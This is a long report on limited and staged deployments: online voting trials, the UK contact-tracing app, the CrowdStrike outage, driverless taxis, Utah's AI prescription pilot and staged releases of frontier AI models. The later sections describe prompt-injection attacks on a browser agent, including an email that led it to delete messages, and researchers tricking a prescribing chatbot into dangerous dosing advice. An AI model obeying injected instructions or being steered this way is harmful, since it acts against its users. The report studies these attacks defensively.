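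Specter and J. Alex Halderman, who had led the Michigan team in Washington, D.C., then examined the replacement, OmniBallot. They concluded in *Security Analysis of the Democracy Live Online Voting System* that returning ballots through it was a severe risk and could let attackers alter results without detection. Delaware and New Jersey stopped using it, while other places continued. West Virginia had responded quickly to evidence about one product, but the evidence raised doubts about online voting as a whole.

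### The Isle of Wight, 2020

In May 2020 the UK government tested a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, an island of about 140,000 people off the south coast of England. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so it could warn people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Health and council workers could install it from 5 May and other residents from 7 May. The government hoped to extend it nationwide within weeks.

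The government also published the source code. Vanessa Teague, one of the researchers who had exposed the Swiss flaws, examined it with Chris Culnane, and they reported several security weaknesses that month. The government abandoned the app on 18 June because it detected only 4% of iPhones and 75% of Android phones, not because of the security weaknesses. If people carried equal numbers of each, the app would have missed about 60% of phones.

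Apple limits what an app can do over Bluetooth when the app is not in use, and engineers had warned about this before the trial. The government could therefore have found the problem by testing a few dozen phones in a laboratory. But the trial kept the failure to one island, and human contact tracers were already working across England when the app was dropped.

The government switched to a method designed by Apple and Google, which detected 99% of phones but was worse at estimating how far apart they were. The new app had another limited trial in August, again including the Isle of Wight, before its release in England and Wales on 24 September.

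### Moscow, 2019

Moscow held a trial of online voting in its city parliament election on 8 September 2019. Voters in 3 of the 45 districts could register to vote online instead of at a polling station.

The city published part of the source code on 17 July and offered up to 2 million roubles, about $30,000, for successful attacks. In one challenge, it released a public key and some encrypted messages. An attack counted as successful if somebody decrypted the messages within 12 hours, the length of the voting day. This criterion is good because it is precise and corresponds to a real danger.

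Pierrick Gaudry, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, needed only minutes to break the system's encryption. Gaudry and Golovnev (2019) explain how in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System*. The system computed its public key by raising a known number to a secret power and taking the remainder after dividing by a prime. For example, if the number is 5, the secret power is 6 and the prime is 23, the public key is 8, the remainder when 5⁶ = 15,625 is divided by 23. Anyone can recover the 6 by trying a few powers. The method is secure only if the prime is so large that no known technique can find the power in time.

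The primes in Moscow's voting system had fewer than 256 bits, or about 77 digits, a size that mathematicians had already broken in the 1990s. The designers encrypted each vote three times with three different keys, perhaps to make up for this. But an attacker can work on each key separately, so breaking three keys takes only about three times as much work as breaking one. Gaudry's software found the three keys in 425, 507 and 314 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, a total of about 21 minutes.

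Anyone with the secret keys could have read the votes on the system's public blockchain as they arrived and followed the result during the day. Publishing partial results while voting continues is illegal in Russia. The city's server could also identify who had sent each vote, so voters would have had to trust whoever ran it to keep their choices secret.

The developers increased the key to 1,024 bits and dropped the triple encryption. On 27 August, 12 days before the election, *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Golovnev, 2019) showed that the new version still leaked information. Each candidate had a random-looking number, and about half of all numbers share a mathematical property that the encryption failed to hide. There was about a 50% chance that only one of the two leading candidates had a number with this property, in which case an observer could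 tell most of their votes apart.

The designers at first denied that this was a threat. But the software that volunteers received for a last public trial on 28 August already contained a fix, although the published code did not. The city updated the published code on 6 September, two days before the vote, so outsiders had no realistic chance to examine the final version.

### Was Moscow right to go ahead?

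The public test improved the system. Gaudry and Golovnev accept that nobody was likely to break the final encryption within 12 hours, but they think the system as a whole was still far from secure. It had no public specification, and the developers had made large changes in a hurry. For instance, in the first repair the developers moved the decryption of votes to a different part of the system a couple of weeks before the election.

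More than 10,000 people voted online. In one of the three districts, the winner's margin was less than 100 votes, so an attacker who could switch 50 votes would have reversed the result. If online voters were spread evenly across the three districts, those 50 votes would have been about 1.5% of the online votes in that district. The two known flaws exposed votes but did not let anyone change them. However, a system in which two serious flaws were found in a month may have others.

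The cap was badly designed for this danger. Limiting the trial to 3 districts protected the other 42, but the city seems not to have limited the share of voters who could take part within those 3. If it had spread the same 10,000 voters over all 45 districts, each would have had about 220 online voters. An attacker would then have had to switch almost a quarter of a district's online votes to overcome the same margin.

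A few hours after the vote, the organisers cut off access to the blockchain that was supposed to let people check the count. Journalists at the news site Meduza had saved the data, and they decrypted 9,810 votes. According to Gaudry and Golovnev, the statistics raised questions about the fairness of the election that could not be settled from the data alone. The head of Russia's Central Election Commission said the experiment should not be extended nationwide in the coming years.

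### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers in airlines, hospitals, banks and governments. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out an update with new instructions for detecting attacks, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

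CrowdStrike had no trial group for these updates. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that it had sent them "to all customers in one session" and released 10 to 12 of them a day.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration data can crash a computer too, but the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the faulty update contained only this kind of data, which did not go through these stages.

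CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to detection rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. In the company's tests, the rules accepted anything for the 21st piece, so the program never looked for it. The July update was the first to require a particular value for that piece, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist. Windows crashed because the program ran in the core of the operating system.

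CrowdStrike had released four sets of rules of this kind in March and April without trouble, and it cites those releases as one reason it trusted the new ones. But none of the four used the 21st piece of information, so they could not have triggered the fault, and a hundred more releases like them would have been no better evidence that the new rules were safe.

A small first stage would have worked very well here because the crash was immediate, obvious and almost certain on any affected machine that received the update. If CrowdStrike had sent it to a random 1% of those machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would not have needed a public attack test, although an outside reviewer might have spotted the mismatch.

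Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. People had to fix many of them by hand, at least at first, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected software to be back online. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) cites an estimate that the outage would cost the largest US companies more than $5.4 billion.

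### What CrowdStrike changed

*Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) lists six changes at CrowdStrike, including better checks, wider tests and gradual release. CrowdStrike now releases an update internally first, then to successive groups of customers, called rings, and can withdraw it if problems appear. Customers can choose to receive updates early, at general release or later, or to refuse them. A customer might put its test machines in the first ring and its most important servers in the last.

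Waiting is risky because a computer without the newest update may not detect the newest attack. Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike could not override a customer's choice even in an emergency. Customers' choices also determine which computers are in the early rings. If they all put only simple test machines there, a fault that affects hospital servers might not appear until a later ring.

CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code and release process. These reviews are useful but not fully independent, since CrowdStrike chose and pays the reviewers. CrowdStrike also changed its software to address the slow recovery. According to its *One Year Later* (2025), the software can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and put it into a safe mode without human help.

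Microsoft has since required the security firms in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

### How the cases compare

| Case | First exposed to real use | What testers had | Decision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., 2010 | nobody | source code and network diagram | online return dropped | test halted about 36 hours after the attack ended |
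| Voatz, West Virginia | voters from 2 counties, then 144 voters from 21 counties | the public app | replaced by another online system | about two weeks after the analysis |
| UK contact-tracing app, 2020 | one island | source code, and results from real use | abandoned for another design | about six weeks after the trial began |
| Moscow, 2019 | over 10,000 voters in 3 districts | part of the source code | repaired, vote held on schedule | last repair published two days before the vote |
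| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | no public test | update withdrawn | 78 minutes |

In all three voting cases, a small group of university researchers found flaws that the organisers had missed, and did so without needing real votes. Publishing the code made this easier, but researchers also found flaws in Voatz, which kept its code secret. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery, since the analysis of Voatz came more than a year after West Virginia's general election, while the flaws in Washington, D.C. and Moscow became known before anyone had voted.

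*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how an uninvited team found a serious flaw in the Australian state's online voting system while an election was under way. By then, people had cast enough votes through the vulnerable system to affect a seat in parliament. When a flaw is found during an election, officials must either close a voting channel or keep using one they know is unsafe.

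A bad result did not automatically stop any of these systems. Moscow had the most precise criterion, but it determined only who had won the challenge. When Gaudry met it with hours to spare, the rules did not require the city to postpone the vote. Washington, D.C. apparently had no formal threshold for stopping either, but officials would have found it very hard to defend a system that had played a university's fight song during the test.

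Stopping a system is easier if people have another way to do the same thing. Overseas voters from Washington, D.C. could vote by mail, and the UK had human contact tracers. West Virginia's alternative was a different online system, which made Voatz easy to drop but did not remove the risk. An alternative is not always enough, since Moscow kept its online voting even though voters could have gone to a polling station. CrowdStrike's customers had no alternative once their computers had crashed, so only prevention or a faster recovery would have helped them.

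These cases do not show how often limited trials fail, because failures are much more likely than successes to be written up. Suppose 20 of 100 trials fail, and researchers or journalists write up half of the failures but only 1 in 20 of the successes. The published record would contain 10 failures and 4 successes, and a reader would conclude that about 70% of trials fail.

*An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) says that online voting systems are deployed and then found insecure "one after another", and lists those of Washington, D.C., Estonia, Australia and Switzerland as well as Voatz and Democracy Live. This is strong evidence that secure online voting is difficult, but weaker evidence about systems in general that start small, since most of them do not have to keep votes secret and still prove that the count is right. Some failures are also missing from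 the record, especially those that nobody noticed. For example, officials in Washington, D.C. might have considered their mock election a success if the Michigan team had not left a song behind.

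## How have driverless cars and medical AI been released under limits?

California requires companies to test driverless cars in stages before selling rides. Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, with doctors checking every renewal at first and only a sample later. In both states, officials can tighten the limits or end the deployment, but most of the evidence they use comes from the companies.

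### California's ladder of permits

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge a fare.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later than others. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives these steps for cars and other light vehicles:

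| Step | Who is in control | Needed before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | the software, with a safety driver ready to take over | 50,000 test miles |
| Driverless testing | the software | another 50,000 test miles |
| Commercial deployment | the software | a CPUC permit, to charge passengers |

California, which previously barred heavy trucks from driverless testing, now requires them to complete 500,000 miles at each testing step. Every manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Koopman recommends, covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operation.

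The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 37% chance of completing 100,000 miles without a crash. That distance provides almost no evidence about deaths, since it is less than a two-thousandth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The manufacturer's own safety case therefore has to provide nearly all the assurance.

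The DMV judges whether the evidence is good enough, and it can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define this term. That lets officials act on a danger nobody foresaw, but a company can't tell in advance which result would lead the DMV to revoke its permit.

The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Companies must report collisions, total mileage, system failures, vehicles that get stuck, and hard braking, which is a rough measure of near misses.

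### Cruise, 2022–2024

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through an earlier version of this staged process. In June 2022 the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, using up to 30 cars, only at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. The city's fire department had objected, citing dozens of cases in which driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour but acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

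A week later, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

That cap was in force on the evening of 2 October, when a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

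Cruise met DMV officials the next day. Its staff knew about the dragging by then but did not mention it. Cruise later said it had played the whole video, while the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what had happened, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some of their meetings. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency more than a week after the meeting.

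On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and it then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Cruise had resumed testing only with human drivers by the time General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

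None of Cruise's expansions depended on a test by people outside the company. The DMV and the CPUC assessed applications, plans and crash reports that Cruise had written. The fire department's complaints were independent evidence, but the department had no power to block an expansion.

It is unclear whether an independent test would have found the fault. The sequence of events was unusual, so a tester with a list of standard traffic situations would probably have missed it. But any tester looking for ways a taxi could injure someone would sensibly check what it does after hitting a person, and could do so on a closed track with a dummy. Automatically sending the DMV the car's full recording would have been a simpler remedy for the dispute over the video, because the DMV would not have needed to rely on what Cruise chose to point out.

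### Legal limits on the number of vehicles

US federal law caps the number of driverless vehicles only when their design doesn't meet federal safety standards. Some of these standards are written for vehicles with a human driver and require, for instance, certain manual controls. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. A driverless taxi converted from an ordinary car that keeps its steering wheel needs no exemption, so the cap doesn't limit how many a company can build.

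Congress has repeatedly considered raising the limit. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it to 25,000 in the first year and eventually to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. A 2026 House bill proposed 90,000.

The difference is large if the vehicles work as taxis. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, then at the average US fatality rate, 2,500 vehicles would be involved in between one and two deaths a year and 90,000 in about 49. A design twice as dangerous as average would double those numbers. The current cap keeps the harm from such a design tolerable, but a good safety record does not raise the cap, so a design that has proved safe stays limited indefinitely.

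The European Union adopted rules in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles, but only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. The process is closer to requiring an independent test before release than anything in the American system. A national authority, or a technical service it designates, must examine the manufacturer's safety case and test the vehicle on a track and in traffic. The manufacturer normally pays, so the examiners face some commercial pressure, but they produce their own evidence. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to move beyond small series, starting with automated parking.

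### Growth and recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, doubled its paid rides from about 200,000 a week in February 2025 to about 400,000 a week in February 2026. Tesla started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a handful of cars, which carried invited customers and had an employee in the passenger seat. It began removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Its competitor Pony.ai had more than 1,000 taxis by the end of 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026.

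Waymo's failures during this growth did not lead to anything like Cruise's suspension. In May 2025 it recalled the software of 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains. In December it recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. Austin's school district had counted about 20 such violations, several of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, and Waymo declined.

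A software "recall" is usually an update that the company sends to the cars over the internet. The cars stay in service, and the company judges whether the repair works, at least at first. This is quick and convenient, but the Austin violations show that it can leave the public exposed to a fault the company wrongly believes it has fixed.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo paused the service. A fleet of ten cars would probably have sent too few requests to cause much delay, so a cap on fleet size would have directly limited the harm in this case.

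### An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend enforcement of certain rules for companies that want to test AI. The office used this power for Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor having to write them. The service opened in January 2026.

A patient confirms their identity, photographs the old prescription or pill bottle and answers a chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system checks a national prescription database and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription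 Renewals* (2026).

The stages are in Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | no limit | 5–10% of renewals each month |

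Press reports described the first phase differently. Doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported the review as Doctronic's own requirement.

Testing 250 patients in each drug class provides much more evidence than testing 250 in total. The list of drugs has at least nine classes, from heart medicines to contraceptives, so 250 patients spread evenly over nine classes would give about 28 per class. If the system made no dangerous errors among 28 patients, the 95% upper bound on its error rate in that class would still be about 10%, compared with 1.2% if it made none among 250. A single count of 250 patients might not show that a system is reliable for allergy tablets but unreliable for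 blood thinners.

The agreement lists what will be measured in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set the scores needed to pass. The first-phase measures also include the share of requests the system approves, which is a weak indicator of safety because a system that missed problems would approve more requests. The office can change or end the pilot at any time, so moving to the next phase is mostly at its discretion.

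Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. Safely renewing a prescription is also a different task from the one studied, because it depends on noticing what has changed since a doctor first prescribed the drug.

### The outside security test

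Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, examined Doctronic's public chatbot without being part of the pilot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard's researchers used fairly simple techniques to make the chatbot spread false claims about vaccines and give dangerous advice about drugs, including a tripled dose of an opioid. Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic in January and received an automated reply saying it was resolved. Mindgard found that it was not and wrote again, but Doctronic's support system closed the second report too.

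Doctronic replied that its Utah service has additional checks and never renews opioids, whatever the chatbot has been led to write. This answers the most alarming example well but is less convincing for the permitted drugs, because a manipulated conversation might still influence a recommendation or the summary a doctor reads.

In its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged the possible weaknesses but concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That conclusion does not cover patients who try to obtain drugs they should not have. The agreement did not require an outside attack test before the next phase, so the office could consider Mindgard's findings but was not bound by them.

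### Doctors object

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) in January that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. The strongest local objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only once the service was running. They argued that every prescription renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

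The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It promised to begin the second phase only after the first had shown consistent safety, and invited the board to review the data.

This was a reasonable ground for not suspending the first phase, in which a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets it, but it does not address the board's concern about the later phases. Suppose the service grows to 10,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A random 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all ten dangerous renewals, and a 10% sample would still have a 35% chance.

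Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised two other concerns in a medical journal, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She said the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured someone, and that a company might change its system substantially after approval without the same scrutiny. Mello is also on Utah's advisory group for AI in healthcare.

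It is also unclear whether the pilot needs federal approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

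### What the first results show

Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who judged the referral justified in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest.

Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and for about 65 of these the doctor would want more information first, such as a laboratory result. In the third phase, most of those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Not all of these renewals would be harmful. Early in the pilot, the office reported that the disagreements analysed so far carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk, and that it knew of no serious safety incident.

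The doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might agree with a bad recommendation. A better test would have independent doctors interview some of the patients again, without seeing the chatbot's notes.

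The state has since started an independent evaluation, which is also meant to check the data Doctronic reports. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, state officials added that doctors agreed with the system about as often as with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best possible score on this measure, and the cases where doctors disagree matter more than the percentage.

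In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The limits have stayed in place so far, although slow demand could also explain part of the delay.

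### Stricter terms for the next pilots

Utah announced three more medical pilots on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health runs the most ambitious one, in which an app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels, including to people who have never used them. Doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, and then check at least 10% each month.

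Nolla's agreement sets pass marks, unlike Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that doctors must agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions before the next phase, and that the app must not miss a single "hard stop", a patient who should not receive the drug. Nolla's acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs Doctronic renews, yet Doctronic's 91% would fall below Nolla's 95% threshold.

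With 100 patients, the first criterion is a moderately strong test, because an app whose true rate of agreement was 91% would have only about a 10% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The second is much weaker. If 5 of the 100 patients have a hard stop, an app that misses one in five such patients would still have a 33% chance of catching all 5. The state could easily strengthen the second test by adding invented patients with hard stops, just as the organiser of a security test can plant harmless flaws.

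Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state now consults independent clinicians and a working group of the board on new proposals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also help oversee the expanded programme. The first pilot went ahead despite the board's protest, which seems to have improved the later pilots.

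### Testing in real conditions under the EU's AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems on real people before the systems have met all the requirements for sale. It covers uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The Act limits the length of these trials and gives the people in them the right to refuse.

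The developer submits a plan to the national authority describing the test's aims, methods, places, people and duration. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests may proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test does not negatively affect the people concerned. Qualified staff must oversee every test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test.

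The Act sets no maximum number of participants. An authority can object to the number in a plan, but a busy or understaffed one might let the 30 days pass without responding, which counts as approval. That is a poor safeguard for a system that could affect thousands of people in six months. The requirement that decisions be reversible protects people better, because it excludes the trials in which a mistake would matter most. It could allow a trial in hiring, where an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but not one in stroke care, where a hospital cannot always make up for an hour's delay in treatment.

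These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. They would apply no later than December 2027 for uses like those above and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also proposed allowing real-world testing for more of those products. Driverless cars and medical devices have had separate European rules for approval and trials.

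### Did the limits match the dangers?

| Case | What the authorities limited | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | number of cars by day and by night | a car moved off with a person underneath, and the company did not tell regulators |
| Waymo, Austin, 2025 | no cap on the fleet | cars passed stopped school buses |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | permits, with no fixed fleet size | many cars needed remote help at once |
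| Doctronic, 2026 | drugs, renewal periods and unreviewed renewals | outsiders manipulated the public chatbot; no serious injury reported |

Cruise's cap reduced the number of cars that might encounter an injured pedestrian, but each car would have behaved the same way. A rule requiring a car that hits a person to stay where it is until a human has checked around it would have prevented the dragging, whatever the size of the fleet. Regulators could hardly have written that rule without knowing that the software might move the car, and they would have needed tests or a good analysis of what happens after a crash to find that out.

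Consent protects a patient in Utah, who can ask for a doctor, but not the woman in San Francisco or the children in Austin, who had not chosen to use a driverless taxi. Limits on where and when the taxis operate may protect people like them more than a cap on the number of customers. The school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop operating near schools for a few hours a day, but it had no power to require this.

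## How are the strongest AI models released in stages, and who decides when access widens?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a powerful new model to selected organisations before offering it, or a more restricted version of it, to the public. The companies mostly decided for themselves when to widen access. In June, however, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models and persuaded OpenAI to start with a small group of partners. None of the three named in advance a test score that would keep a model from wider release.

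### A browser agent with 1,000 users

A smaller release in 2025 came closer to a capped deployment with published measurements. In August, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an AI agent that reads web pages, clicks and types in a user's browser. The company admitted 1,000 Max plan subscribers from a waiting list.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an email containing instructions to delete the user's messages, which the agent followed without asking. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company said it wanted this rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

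Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The tests used a non-default mode in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Anthropic limited the kind of use in the pilot as well as the number of users, by blocking financial websites and asking people with safety-critical set-ups not to join.

Anthropic published new figures each time it widened access:

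| Stage | Who could use the agent | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | all Max subscribers | 1.4% with the model Opus 4.5 |
| General release, 2026 | everyone on a paid plan | 0–0.3% with the newest models |

Anthropic warned in November that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. At 1.4%, an agent that meets 50 such attacks has about an even chance of obeying at least one.

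The three figures are not comparable, because Anthropic changed the test between stages. By 2026 no attack in the old test worked on its newest models, so it switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the new attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, about twelve times the rate Anthropic had published when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. The earlier test had evidently missed a lot, though some of the difference may come from other changes in the method.

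The tests that decide whether access widens need new attacks at every stage. Anthropic trains its models on attacks that have succeeded before, so a lower attack success rate on an old test may only show that the model has learned to resist those attacks.

### Mythos goes to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely.

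Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

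Anthropic first expanded access on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also said it would need highly robust safeguards against misuse before general release. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed them yet. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with what it described as the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model.

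The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. But the condition was too vague for anyone outside the company to check, because "highly robust" could mean that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, or in 10,000.

### Fable 5 is withdrawn

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

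The order limited who could use the models based on nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut out everyone to comply.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Before launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The government acted on a new report three days after the release.

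The government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic blocked the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It also cites a reported letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

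### GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 partners

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June with participants it described as trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sharing the names gives officials a slightly weaker role than approving the participants would. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 participants.

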